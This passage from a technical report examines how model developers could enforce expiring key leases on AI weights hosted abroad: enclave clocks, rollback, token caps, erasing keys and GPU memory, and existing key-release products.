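The hypervisor requests the frequency and enables Secure TSC at launch, so the enclave should confirm both before it accepts a lease. These features protect against hostile software, but a host with a laboratory might still tamper with the circuit that drives the counter.

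Trach and colleagues list the TPM as the only one of five common time sources that the operating system does not control. But the operating system delivers the TPM's readings and can delay one until after the lease has expired. A reading therefore proves only the minimum time that has passed, while enforcing a lease requires knowing the maximum. Bettinger and colleagues add that an attacker who owns the TPM can configure its clock to drift by up to 32.5 percent. If the clock ran slow by that much, a six-hour lease would last almost nine hours.

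A network time server can sign its replies so that the host can't forge them. *Trusted and Transparent Time-Stamping Through TEEs and Network Time Security* (Nießen and Paverd, 2026), for example, combines enclaves with an authenticated time protocol to date documents. The host can still delay a reply, and during an outage no reply arrives. If an enclave can reach a time server in the developer's country, it can probably also reach the home key service and renew its lease.

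### What researchers have built

Most of this research uses Intel SGX, an older type of enclave that protects part of one program instead of a whole virtual machine. SGX once came with a trusted clock. *SvTPM* (2019), a design for virtual security chips, used it to get the number of seconds since a reference point. Intel deprecated the clock in 2020.

Trach and colleagues observed that the host can alter the time-stamp counter only while the enclave is interrupted, so their leaseholder trusts the counter during an uninterrupted stretch and must renew the lease after every interruption. The leaseholder checks the counter's speed by timing a random-number instruction whose pace doesn't depend on the processor's frequency settings. This check is rough enough that an attacker could slow the counter by about 40 percent with a good chance of going unnoticed. To compensate, Trach and colleagues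 doubled the lease on the granting side, although they calculated that a factor of 2.64 was needed.

The renewals are a bigger problem for model weights. On a system tuned to reduce interruptions, uninterrupted stretches averaged 15 milliseconds at normal priority and 650 milliseconds at real-time priority. Under this rule, an enclave would typically lose its lease within about a second of a cable cut, even if T were six hours.

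T3E, another SGX design, gets the time from a TPM and limits how many times the enclave can use each reading. If the host delays the next reading, the enclave reaches the limit and stalls. Bettinger and colleagues object that the right limit depends on the code, the workload and the hardware. Setting it too low blocks honest work, but raising it lets an attacker delay readings for longer before the enclave stalls.

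Triad uses three enclaves on a local network. When the operating system interrupts one, it marks its own time as unreliable and asks a sibling for a fresh reading. If all three have been interrupted, they ask an outside time server. Fernandez and colleagues bound the error of a timestamp requested while an enclave is stopped by

ε = Δ + RTT

where Δ is the time spent outside the enclave and RTT the round-trip time of the messages. In a sample run, the three clocks had mean errors below a millisecond, and the largest single error was about 28 milliseconds. But the bound grows with the pause. After a three-hour stop, it is three hours plus the round trip.

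The original Triad paper did not test any attacks, so Bettinger and colleagues wrote an open version and attacked it. Without interference, its clocks drifted by 110 to 210 parts per million, while NTP, the internet's usual time protocol, allows 15. At 210 parts per million, a clock drifts by less than five seconds in six hours. When one machine's operating system interfered with its enclave's calibration, that enclave's clock lost 91 milliseconds every second, enough to stretch a six-hour lease by 36 minutes. Interference in the other direction made the clock run fast, and the honest machines followed it, because a Triad enclave adopts a sibling's time when that time is ahead of its own.

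Bettinger and colleagues stress the fast clock because its error spreads, but a slow clock is worse for a lease because it delays expiry. Frequent interruptions limited the damage by making the slow enclave check its time against other enclaves, but an operating system can prevent those checks by withholding interruptions.

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), the successor design, removes both weaknesses. Its enclaves compare clocks without adopting each other's time, and each stops trusting its own clock after a set interval, even if nothing has interrupted it. The design allows a drift of 15 microseconds per second against an outside time server, or 960 microseconds between checks 64 seconds apart. It works if fewer than half of the machines are hostile, but at a leased site the host controls every machine in the building, and the time server is probably on the other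 side of the broken cable. Adding enclaves in other countries would restore the honest majority, but the leased site would need that same cable to reach them.

A different approach protects the clock in firmware. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) presents Keyfort, a toolkit for enclaves on RISC-V, an open processor design. Keyfort reserves the clock register for a small layer of trusted firmware, so the operating system can't change it. The addition took about 50 lines of code.

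Keyfort gives the enclave two clocks. One counts all the time since the device last restarted, including time when the enclave is paused, and the other counts only the time the enclave has spent running. The running-time clock suits a car feature that the owner pays for by the hour. It would be a mistake to use it for a lease, because the host could pause the enclave repeatedly and spread six hours of use over a month.

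Keyfort targets cars and small devices. For a whole virtual machine in a data center, Secure TSC or the TDX counter is the most promising basis for a lease, because it can keep counting through an outage or a pause. Bettinger and colleagues caution that these larger enclaves contain more code to audit and that researchers are still exploring how to attack them.

### Counting six hours safely

The expiry rule has to hold even if the network is slow and the counter drifts as far as its specification allows. Let c be the time that the enclave's counter has measured since it sent its evidence, and let ρ be the largest fraction by which the counter can run slow. When a real interval x has passed, the counter shows at least (1 − ρ)·x. The enclave should therefore stop as soon as

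c ≥ (1 − ρ)·T

At that moment, no more than T has passed since it sent the evidence, so the lease in the home record has not yet run out. Gray and Cheriton's formula subtracts an estimate of the message times, which is unnecessary when the count starts at sending.

Take a six-hour lease, a reply that arrives two minutes after the enclave sent its evidence, and a counter that may be 0.1 percent slow. Six hours is 21,600 seconds, so the drift allowance is 21.6 seconds and the enclave stops when its counter shows 5 hours, 59 minutes and 38.4 seconds. About 5 hours, 57 minutes and 38 seconds remain when the reply arrives. For evidence sent at midnight, the rule compares with two less careful ones as follows:

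| Rule | Stops at, if the counter is accurate | Stops at, if it is 0.1% slow |
|---|---|---|
| Count from sending, with the drift allowance | 05:59:38 | 06:00:00 |
| Count from sending, no allowance | 06:00:00 | 06:00:22 |
| Count from the reply's arrival, no allowance | 06:02:00 | 06:02:22 |

If nobody tampers with the network, the developer loses at most a couple of minutes under the careless rules. But a hostile host can delay the reply and extend the last lease by the length of the delay.

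The same factor should apply to the grace period, so the enclave wipes its keys when c reaches (1 − ρ)·(T + g). If the home key service's clock might also run 0.1 percent fast, the total allowance for six hours rises to about 43 seconds.

The choice of ρ matters far more than the arithmetic. Allowing for a TPM that the host has set 32.5 percent slow would shorten every six-hour lease by 1 hour and 57 minutes. Without that allowance, the host would get up to 2 hours and 53 minutes of extra use.

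Heartbeats can help catch a slow counter. The enclave can include its count in each signed report, and the home key service can compare the count with its own clock. If the service accepts evidence only within a minute of sending the nonce, the host can hide at most two minutes of lost time by varying message delays. That limit applies to the whole run, so over a week it amounts to 0.02 percent. However, the host could leave the counter alone for a month, then cut the link and slow it down. A good record therefore doesn't justify a small ρ unless the hardware also prevents the host from slowing the counter.

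### Pauses

The drift allowance does not cover a clock that stops. If the enclave relies on a counter that keeps running during a pause, the pause counts against the lease. The enclave can't serve anyone while paused, so the lease is still enforced if the program checks the time before doing anything useful on resuming. However, the enclave also can't wipe its keys and weights during the pause, so they stay in memory.

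The program may not know that it has resumed. SGX has a feature that runs code of the developer's choice after an interruption. A program in a virtual machine can look for a jump in the counter. To be safe, it should make these checks before it releases any output:

1. If the counter shows less than the last reading in memory, the clock has gone back. The program should treat the lease as lapsed.
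2. If the counter has passed the expiry time, the program should turn away new requests, and if it has also passed the grace period, it should wipe its keys and weights.
3. If the counter has jumped by more than a set amount, such as ten seconds, the program should require a new heartbeat before it serves again, even if the lease has time left.

The third check is optional and reduces uptime somewhat. *TriHaRd* has a similar threshold for suspiciously long interruptions. The check makes sense for a lease because a host might pause an enclave to copy its memory or work on the hardware. But hosts also pause machines for maintenance, and if that happened during a link outage, the model would stay down until the link came back.

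The program can still be interrupted between checking the time and acting on it. It could find a minute left on the lease, be paused for three hours, and send an answer as soon as it resumed. Trach and colleagues prevented this with a hardware feature that performs the check and the output as one transaction and cancels both if an interruption comes between them. The processor's smallest cache limits the size of a transaction, so it could never cover the computation of a long answer, though it might cover the release of a finished piece of text. Without such a feature, the program can check the time before every few words, so the host gains only a few words from each pause.

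### Snapshots and restored state

Restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a machine's state, returns the machine to the moment the copy was made. This rollback undermines a lease even if the clock is perfect. Suppose the enclave writes "four hours left" to its encrypted disk so it can recover after a crash. The host can copy the disk, let the four hours run out, restart the enclave with the old copy and get four more hours. Encryption and signatures don't help, because the old record is genuine. Chockler and Gotsman point out that an enclave's protection applies only while its program runs, and that an attacker can undetectably revert its stored state after the power goes off.

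Storing the expiry as a counter value is no better if the counter resets to zero at each restart, because an expired lease would count as unexpired again.

The simplest defense is to keep the lease's expiry time only in memory, like the instance key, so that a restart ends the lease. But a crash during an outage then takes the model down until the link returns.

Developers who want leases to survive a restart need a record that the host can't turn back, usually a monotonic counter, which can only go up. The enclave stores the counter's value with its saved state and rejects any state with an old value. Keyfort keeps such counters in its trusted firmware, with an overhead of less than 1.5 percent. According to *CVM-Store*, confidential virtual machines have no monotonic counters of their own, so its design relies on an outside trusted party and sends that party updates in batches. The host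 can always go back to the last confirmed batch. A crash loses at most one batch in the safer mode and at most two in the faster mode.

If the trusted party is in the developer's country, this approach also fails in an outage. In *ROTE*, Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) argue that a single platform cannot prevent rollback efficiently, and they have several processors assist one another. At a leased site, the host would again own those processors, but it would have to defeat their enclaves as well as restart them.

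A full snapshot of a running enclave would be more serious, because it would include the lease and the instance key. The host should not be able to make a usable one, since the hardware encrypts the memory. But if a platform offers migration between servers, the developer has to be sure that the old copy stops before the new one starts, as Keyfort's migration protocol requires. Otherwise, two copies could serve under one lease. The home key service would detect this at the next renewal, when both copies presented the same lease number, but the duplication would go undetected during an outage.

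### Limits that need no clock

A lease can also run out after a fixed amount of work. The home key service would let the enclave process a set number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and the enclave would subtract from that balance before each piece of work. Slowing the clock or pausing the enclave would not increase the balance.

Suppose a site handles 50,000 tokens a second on average and 100,000 at its peak. The developer caps a six-hour lease at 2.16 billion tokens, enough for six hours at the peak rate, so that heavy use never ends the lease early. If a hostile host slowed the time counter by 40 percent, the lease would last ten hours, but at the peak rate the cap would still end it after six.

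The cap is much weaker against someone who uses the model sparingly. At 1,000 tokens a second, 2.16 billion tokens last 25 days. A thief who wanted to train a copy on the model's answers might need enough tokens to reach the cap, but one who wanted help with a single cyberattack probably wouldn't. So a cap can supplement a time limit but can't replace it.

Rollback is as dangerous for a token balance as for a stored expiry time. *MammothDP* (2026) addresses the same problem for an enclave that answers statistical questions about private data until it has used up a "privacy budget". The design requires the enclave to check the latest value of the budget and refuse older saved states, and also to resume answering after a crash. A leased model that kept its balance only in memory would meet the rollback requirement but not the restart requirement, because every crash would erase the remaining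 balance.

A cap also creates a new way to interrupt the service. During an outage, a customer who sent enough long prompts could use up the site's whole balance, so the enclave would also need a limit for each customer.

Token limits suit the grace period better than the main lease, because the developer can estimate how many tokens the unfinished answers need. If 500 answers were unfinished, with at most 4,000 tokens left in each, a grace allowance of two million tokens would be enough, and the host could not get more tokens by slowing the clock.

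## What a lapsed lease erases

When a lapsed lease's grace period ends, the program in the enclave wipes its keys and the weights. By then there are copies and traces of the model across the site. Removing them takes several different actions, and some of them cannot be removed at all.

The table compares five of these actions. The home key service can refuse to issue a key. The enclave can wipe its keys and overwrite the rest of its memory. Someone can reset the GPU or destroy the virtual machine.

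| Item at the site | Refusal at home | Key wipe in the enclave | Overwriting memory | GPU reset | Destroying the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on disk | File stays, but a restarted enclave can't open it | File stays, with no key at the site | No | No | File stays |
| Wrapped weight key | Useless if the wrapping key must come from home | Useless once the wrapping key is gone | Only a copy in memory | No | Useless if the wrapping key was only in memory |
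| Weight key in enclave memory | No | Yes | Yes | Only a copy held by the GPU | Yes |
| Decrypted weights in GPU memory | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only through the GPU reset that follows |
| Staging copies in system memory | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cached attention state | No | No | Yes | The part on the GPU | The part in system memory |
| Fine-tuned models and checkpoints on disk | Only if their keys come from home | Only if the enclave wipes their keys too | No | No | Only if their keys were only in memory |
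| Logs and outputs | No | No | Only unsent ones | No | Only unsent ones |
| Anything copied out earlier | No | No | No | No | No |

### Files that outlast the lease

The encrypted weights stay on the host's disks, and the developer gains nothing by trying to delete them, because the host has had the file since delivery and could have copied it many times. Leaving the file in place also lets the site recover from an outage by fetching a 32-byte key from abroad instead of a terabyte of weights.

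Readable weights can end up on a disk too. NVIDIA's guide *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows an enclave to write weights to encrypted storage inside the virtual machine if the policy permits it. That storage has its own key, which also gives access to the weights, so a lapse has to destroy both the storage key and the weight key. In NVIDIA's design, the virtual machine also removes temporary readable files when it shuts down. An enclave whose lease has lapsed is still running while it waits for the link to return, so it has to remove those files itself.

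Customers may create new weights by fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data). A full checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) contains most of what the developer wanted to protect, so the enclave should encrypt checkpoints under a key that expires with the lease. The home key service should keep a copy of that key so that a cable fault doesn't destroy the customer's work. An adapter (a small set of weights added to the model) is less sensitive because it doesn't work without the main model.

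A lapsed lease does not erase answers that have already left the enclave. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the organization that supplies the data decides where outputs go and how long to keep logs. NVIDIA lists logging by the application among the things that confidential computing does not protect against. Someone who has collected enough answers can train an imitation of the model that will keep working after the lease lapses.

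### Why wiping the key is not enough

A model already loaded into GPU memory runs without its key, so that memory must also be cleared when the lease lapses. Only running code can clear it, whether that code is the enclave's program, the GPU driver in the same virtual machine, or the GPU's firmware.

Erasing the loaded weights is less dependable than withholding a key because it requires the enclave to act. The encrypted file stays unreadable unless the home key service releases a key, but the decrypted weights stay in GPU memory until the enclave erases them or the power goes off.

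Suppose the program crashes at 10:29, a minute before it is due to wipe the weights. If the rest of the virtual machine still works, the driver takes back the program's GPU memory and should scrub it. If the whole virtual machine has crashed, neither the program nor the driver can clear anything. A host can deliberately cause the same result by pausing the virtual machine.

To reduce the risk of accidental failure, the developer could run a small separate program that watches the expiry time and starts the wipe if the main program stops responding. The operating system's crash handler could also try to clear the GPU before the system halts. Neither helps against a host that denies the virtual machine any processor time. A timer inside the GPU that wiped the memory unless the driver kept restarting the timer would be better. However, the scrubbing that researchers have traced on the H100,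 an NVIDIA data center GPU, starts with a command or a reset.

GPU memory also contains the cached attention state, the intermediate results that a model saves for each token so it doesn't have to recompute them. In a model with 80 layers and eight key-value pairs per layer, where each key and each value contains 128 two-byte numbers, the cache takes up about 328 kilobytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The cache reveals more about customers' conversations than about the weights, but a lapse should erase it too. Some serving software moves older parts of the cache to system memory or a disk to make room, so clearing only the GPUs would miss them.

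### Wiping 32 bytes

Zeroization means overwriting a secret in memory so that nobody can recover it. For a 32-byte weight key this looks like one line of code:

```
load_weights(key);
memset(key, 0, 32);   /* the compiler may remove this line */
return;
```

The compiler is the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor. If nothing reads the key after the second line, the compiler can treat that line as having no effect and remove it to save time. The source code then looks correct, but the running program never wipes the key. Programming languages and operating systems offer functions for wiping memory that the compiler must keep, such as `explicit_bzero` and `memset_explicit`. The developer should still check the compiled program, since attestation proves only that the approved program is running, not that it is free of mistakes.

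The key is also likely to exist in more than one place. AES, the usual cipher for this job, expands a 256-bit key into a 240-byte table before it starts, and anyone who has the table can work out the key. Languages such as Python copy and move data without the programmer's knowledge, so overwriting one copy may leave others. An operating system that runs short of memory may write some of it to an area of the disk called swap space, and may save all of it to a file after a crash. Perlman warned in *The Ephemerizer* (2005), a paper on making data disappear, that deleted data can survive in backups and swap space.

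A developer can avoid most of these problems by turning off swap and crash files inside the enclave and giving the key to one small component, written in a language with direct control over memory. That component should wipe the key and its expanded table as soon as the model has loaded, unless the design keeps the key for reloads.

Where the virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU, the weights themselves need the same care. Once the model is on the GPU, the program should overwrite the readable copies in the virtual machine's memory, which are no longer needed, so that less remains to erase when the lease lapses.

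The virtual machine's memory has a second protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with its own temporary key. When the host destroys the virtual machine, the processor can discard that key, which makes anything left in the memory chips unreadable. The enclave can request a shutdown, but a hostile host can leave the stopped machine and its memory key in place, so the program should overwrite its secrets before it shuts down.

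### Clearing a GPU

NVIDIA publishes few details of how its GPUs clear memory, so Gu and colleagues traced the process on an H100. When software frees a block of GPU memory that needs scrubbing, the driver in the virtual machine writes a list of commands to overwrite it. The driver signs the list and sends it to SEC2, a security processor on the GPU. SEC2 checks the signature and carries out the commands, so the host can't change the list to leave part of the weights in memory.

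The message that reports completion has no such protection. It travels through memory that the host can read and write, and Gu and colleagues found that an attacker could tamper with it. A host might be able to make the driver treat an unfinished scrub as complete. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA.

The enclave can check for itself by having the GPU count nonzero bytes and return the total over an encrypted channel. The developer would have to confirm that this channel is protected, because Gu and colleagues could not inspect CUDA, the closed NVIDIA software that programs use to run work on GPUs.

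Freeing the memory may not start a scrub. PyTorch, a common toolkit for running models, keeps freed blocks in a pool for quick reuse instead of returning them to the driver. A program that deletes the model in PyTorch may therefore leave every weight in GPU memory. Overwriting the weights and then ending the process is safer than only deleting them.

Unlike a scrub alone, a reset triggered by SEC2 can delete all the session keys, which protect traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. It also wipes the memory before the rest of the machine can access it. On the H100, unloading the driver also destroys the virtual machine's session keys, and the GPU will not open a new session until a reset has scrubbed it. So if the enclave can't confirm a scrub, it can still unload the driver. The leftover weights would still be in the memory chips, but ordinary software would not be able to reach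 them.

The session keys also matter because the virtual machine uses them to encrypt the weights when it loads the model. It puts the encrypted weights in a shared buffer, where the GPU collects them. The host can read this buffer, so by recording everything that passes through, it gets a second encrypted copy of the model, which wiping the weight key does not affect.

NVIDIA (2025) warns of a similar attack in the release notes for its confidential computing software. In the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 or H200, the software can't replace the session keys while the virtual machine is running. An attacker could capture the encrypted traffic and try to break it or the key, so NVIDIA tells users to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine to get new keys. A site with a large model would therefore do well to end each lapse with a full restart. Otherwise, one set of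 session keys might decrypt traffic recorded during several leases.

The links between GPUs are a weaker point because traffic across them is not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode. Anyone who tapped those links during the lease could keep a copy of whatever crossed them, and no later wipe would erase that copy.

### Encrypted memory and guarded memory

The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in GPU memory and uses access controls to keep other parties out. A hardware firewall blocks the host from the protected region, and the GPU's own engines can't write readable data outside it. If the memory were encrypted, a failed wipe would matter less, because the GPU could make the contents unreadable by discarding a key.

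Gu and colleagues tested the part of this firewall that guards the GPU's control registers. They read the whole register window, about 4.2 million fields, as a hostile host would. About 8 percent of the fields returned a value other than zero or an error with confidential mode off, and only 1,042 fields did with it on. That is a big improvement, but no public documentation explains what most of the exposed fields do, so outsiders can't tell whether they are harmless.

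Access controls don't protect against someone who reads the memory chips directly. Gu and colleagues place this attack outside the threat model they studied, because the H100's memory sits inside the same package as the processor and opening the package would probably ruin it. This is reassuring if a thief has only one GPU, but a government that had seized a whole data center might have hundreds containing the same weights, and could ruin most of them and still have others to try. It would have to work while the power was on, though, because this type of memory soon loses its contents without power.

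Newer chips do not all work the same way. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe encrypted traffic between the GPU and its memory for one product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips sit outside the GPU. NVIDIA makes no such statement there about Hopper or the B200, a larger Blackwell chip.

| GPU | Protection of its memory in confidential mode | GPUs per virtual machine in the August 2025 release |
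|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Access control | One, or eight in a separate mode |
| Blackwell B200 | No memory encryption described | One |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted traffic to external memory | One |

The RTX PRO 6000 would suit a lease if each reset also gave it a new memory key, but the release notes do not specify whether it does. A trillion-parameter model would not fit, however, because each virtual machine gets only one GPU. For models of that size, the developer had to use the eight-GPU Hopper mode and rely on overwriting.

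### What counts as cryptographic erasure

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. The current US guidance on it is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the second revision of NIST SP 800-88. A 2025 draft of that revision defines sanitization as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so a wipe that would stop a dishonest technician might not count as sanitization against a state laboratory.

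NIST (2025) expands the types of key that organizations may use for cryptographic erasure and directs them to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, for zeroizing the keys. It also clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device might be acceptable.

The guidance is about storage media, so applying it to a lease takes some interpretation. Decrypted weights in an H100 can't qualify for cryptographic erasure because they can be read without a key, so the enclave has to overwrite them. Data in system memory can qualify if the processor discards the key that encrypts the virtual machine's memory.

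A lapsed lease suspends access to the encrypted file on the host's disks but does not erase the file. Even if the enclave has zeroized every key at the site, the home key service still has the weight key, which it needs to return the site to service. If somebody later broke into the home key service, the host's old file would become readable.

When a contract ends for good, the developer can also destroy its own copy of the key, so that anyone who later steals keys from the home key service cannot decrypt the retired site's file. This is practical only if the developer encrypted the model under a different key for each site. If all sites shared one key, closing one would mean sending new encrypted files to all the others.

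The erasure still depends on what happened at the site. The developer can account for the copies of the key kept at home, but it can't inspect a machine that a hostile host has controlled for a year. Its only evidence of erasure there is the attested program's design and perhaps a signed report that the cleanup finished.

### Milliseconds to erase, minutes to reload

Overwriting even a large GPU's memory takes very little time. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, which it can read or write at up to 4.8 terabytes per second:

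141 GB ÷ 4,800 GB/s ≈ 0.029 seconds

Eight GPUs can overwrite their memory in parallel, so clearing all 1,128 gigabytes also takes about 29 milliseconds. The driver's commands and the check afterwards will add to this, and the GPUs may not reach full speed. At a tenth of the speed, the overwrite would still take less than a third of a second. The developer therefore can't use the time needed for clearing as a reason to leave weights in place.

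The check for leftover data should run on the GPU. If the enclave copied all the memory back to the processor instead, the transfer would be the slowest step. In confidential mode the processor has to encrypt and decrypt this traffic, which limited early H100 systems to about 4 gigabytes a second. At that rate, reading back one H200's memory would take 35 seconds.

Reloading after a false lapse, meaning one that a network fault caused and not an attack, takes much longer. For a model of one terabyte:

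| Stage | Speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Read from storage over a 10 Gbit/s link | 1.25 GB/s | 13 min 20 s |
| Read from storage over a 400 Gbit/s link | 50 GB/s | 20 s |
| Encrypted transfer to the GPUs, 4 GB/s in total | 4 GB/s | 4 min 10 s |
| Encrypted transfer to eight GPUs in parallel, 4 GB/s each | 32 GB/s | 31 s |

The stages can overlap, so the slowest one limits the overall speed. The 10 Gbit/s link is slower than the other stages. With a 400 Gbit/s link, the slowest stage is the encrypted transfer, which would take between half a minute and about four minutes at the early H100 speeds, depending on how much the processor can encrypt at once. Decrypting the stored file and preparing the model to serve take extra time.

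These links are inside the host's data center, since the encrypted file is already there. Only the attestation messages and the key have to be sent overseas.

Even a 13-minute load on one server is short compared with the 3 hours 15 minutes of service that the hypothetical site lost on its bad day. But an outage usually makes every lease at a site lapse at about the same time. If 20 servers had to load the model through the same 10 Gbit/s link, the last would be ready after almost four and a half hours. With a shared 400 Gbit/s link, all 20 could read the files in 6 minutes 40 seconds. A developer that expects false lapses should check how fast the host's storage can supply the whole site, or keep an encrypted copy of the model on each server.

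An enclave that keeps the weights until the end of the grace period can renew its lease and serve again at once if the link returns at 10:20, whereas one that wiped everything at 10:00 has to reload the weights. But keeping them in memory gives an attacker up to half an hour longer to try to reach them.

### What an expiring key can promise

Making data expire by destroying a key is an older idea than confidential computing. Perlman's Ephemerizer addressed a conflict between reliability and deletion. Protecting data from fires and disk failures requires many backups, but each backup makes it harder to find and delete every copy. Encryption solves this because an organization can copy the encrypted data as often as it likes and destroy only the key.

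The keys have the same problem on a smaller scale. If an organization backs them up, it may fail to destroy every copy. If it doesn't, it may lose a key by accident and, with it, the data. *File System Design with Assured Delete* assigns the keys to outside services called ephemerizers. Each publishes a set of public keys with expiry dates and destroys the matching private keys on those dates. An ephemerizer needs about 10,000 keys to have one expire each day for 30 years, and any number of customers can share them.

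The file system encrypts all files that expire on a given day with one master key. It encrypts that master key separately for several independent ephemerizers, encrypts the results again with its own secret, and stores them. After a restart, it asks an ephemerizer to unlock the master keys it needs. Perlman used blind decryption, in which the file system disguises each request to hide the master key from the ephemerizer that unlocks it. Ephemerizers don't make backups, but if one loses its keys too soon, the file system can use another.

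Perlman's example of a spy ship resembles a key lease. The ship's files can't be decrypted without a key held elsewhere by a service called the ephemerizer. If an enemy captures the ship, its owner tells the ephemerizer to stop using that key for anyone on board, which doesn't require destroying the key. A home key service can likewise keep the key but refuse requests from a seized data center.

However, once the file system has unlocked its master keys, it can work without the ephemerizers until the next restart. If a ship were captured with its computers running, its files would still be readable. Perlman also acknowledged that the system does not stop users or the file system itself from keeping decrypted copies, and suggested combining it with a tamper-proof reader that would prevent this. An enclave is an attempt to build that reader. If the host can break the enclave, a lease therefore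 loses the protection it adds to the Ephemerizer.

Schneier explains in *File Deletion* that Amazon was able to remove books customers had bought for their Kindles because it controlled the software on every device. A developer with a model hosted abroad has only the attested software to erase anything.

In *Vanish* (2009), Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues tried to make keys expire without a trusted service. Their program encrypted a message with a random key, split the key into shares, and scattered them across Vuze, a file-sharing network with about a million computers. Vuze deleted stored data after eight hours. Once enough shares were gone, nobody could rebuild the key, and every copy of the encrypted message became unreadable.

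The guarantee assumed that everyone with legitimate access was trustworthy, because a recipient could always print the message. It also assumed that attackers would not know which messages they wanted until after the messages had expired, as when a lawyer demands old emails in a divorce case. Geambasu and colleagues argued that anyone preparing for such a demand would have to record the whole network continuously, which they estimated would cost about $860,000 a year.

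In September 2009, two groups of researchers showed that the network was much easier to record. They described their attacks jointly in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues). In a Sybil attack, one party joins a network under many identities. Computers on Vuze copied their stored data to nearby newcomers and repeated this about every half hour, so an attacker only had to join, collect the data and move on. Each stop needed only three minutes, so one fake participant could appear in 160 places in eight hours.

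The attackers could recover the keys of more than 99 percent of Vanish messages by copying the key shares while the network was still distributing them. They did not break the cipher or bring back any deleted share. The cheapest version of the attack would have cost $5,900 a year.

The University of Washington team added defenses to Vanish within a month and reported that these raised the bar for attackers by two orders of magnitude. If that means a hundredfold increase in cost, the attack would have cost about $590,000 a year. A state could afford that easily, though it would be a lot for a private attacker such as a divorce lawyer.

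Neither Vanish assumption holds for leased weights. The developer does not trust the host, and the host knows from the first day what it wants. The encrypted file, the memory and the network traffic are all in the host's own building, so it doesn't have to watch a million computers. Only the enclave keeps the host from copying the key before the lease expires.

Expiry still protects against a compromise that happens after the lease lapses. Suppose a lease lapses on Wednesday, the enclave wipes everything properly, and soldiers take the building on Thursday. They find encrypted disks and empty GPUs, and can't get a key even if they break the enclave on Friday. The wipe would make no difference if an engineer at the site had already extracted the key on Monday.

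### Changing the key after a theft

A developer who suspects that a key has leaked might want to encrypt the model again under a new one. Let W be the weights, k₁ the old key and k₂ the new one. The old and new files are

C₁ = Enc(k₁, W) and C₂ = Enc(k₂, W)

Anyone with C₁ and k₁ can recover W. Creating C₂ changes neither of them, and a thief who has both doesn't need C₂ because it contains the same weights.

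Changing a key works well in many other settings because the secret changes too, or because the owner still controls the old data. After a bank replaces a stolen card, for example, it refuses the old number. But a thief with a stolen weight key can decrypt the weights offline, without anyone's approval.

The new key does protect the weights from an outsider who stole k₁ but never had the file, if the developer replaces C₁ everywhere before the outsider can get a copy. It doesn't protect them from the host, which had C₁ before it had any key. A new key also protects weights that the thief has not yet received, such as the next version of the model.

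A developer who believes that the host has the old key should therefore treat that version of the model as stolen. The developer can stop sending new versions to the site and try to find out how the key leaked, so that the same fault does not expose the next model.

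## What existing systems enforce after the key is delivered

A developer who wanted a key lease in late 2026 would have to build part of it. Several companies offer systems that check a machine before giving it a weight key, but those checks have no effect on a key the machine already has. The main exception is the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from September 2026 that requires the machine to stop serving and wipe its key if it fails to renew its lease. Researchers have also proposed putting the time limit in the chip.

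### One check at startup

NVIDIA designed its 2026 reference architecture for developers whose customers want to run frontier models on equipment they control. These customers want to protect their data and rely less on developers' pay-per-request services. The host is therefore the customer or a company it hires. NVIDIA considers theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk to developers.

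The architecture uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs each workload in a confidential virtual machine. The project's key service, Trustee, includes a broker that releases the weight key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists twelve steps for a deployment. They follow the usual key-release sequence, except that the software supplier and the machine operator also register the measurements they expect. In the last step, the model starts answering customers.

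None of these steps affects a key after its release, so a machine that passes attestation keeps its key even if it would fail a later check. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event" that doesn't delay requests once the model is running. Lease renewals needn't delay requests either, because they run in the background, so avoiding delays is a poor reason to check only once.

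NVIDIA trusts the operator of the machines to keep the service available and accepts that the operator could delete the workload or block the network, though a hostile host that wanted the model would do neither.

NVIDIA's architecture lets the supplier of the confidential computing software run the broker that releases keys, but it does not protect against a compromised administrator of that broker. For a lease, the developer should run the broker itself, in its home country.

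A lease could reuse most of this system. The workload can request another secret from the broker later, and the broker can repeat its checks. The developer would have to add code to the measured workload that makes these requests on a schedule, tracks the time left on the lease, and stops serving and wipes everything if the lease expires.

The AI infrastructure company Corvex opened its commercial product, Secure Model Weights on Confidential Containers, to early customers in March 2026 (Corvex, 2026). The developer releases a decryption key only after verifying the host's hardware and software. Corvex describes some of the keys as "ephemeral", but these only protect the delivery of the weight key. Discarding them after delivery doesn't stop the enclave from using the weight key, as the end of a lease would.

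Corvex protects the delivery with ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. This matters even after a lease expires, because a host that recorded the delivery and later broke its encryption would get the weight key, even if the enclave had wiped its own copy.

Corvex overstates some of its other claims. In its announcement, it says that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have hardware-encrypted memory, but the H100, a Hopper chip, protects its memory with access controls rather than encryption. Seth Demsey, Corvex's co-chief executive, calls the protection "a certainty", although NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels.

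### Tokens that expire and keys that don't

Some of the large cloud companies' key services use attestation tokens that expire. An attestation service examines the hardware's report and issues a token, a signed statement that the machine passed, which the machine then shows to a key service. When the token expires, the machine can no longer use it to request a key, but any key it has already obtained keeps working. These services are therefore less like leases than the expiring tokens can make them seem.

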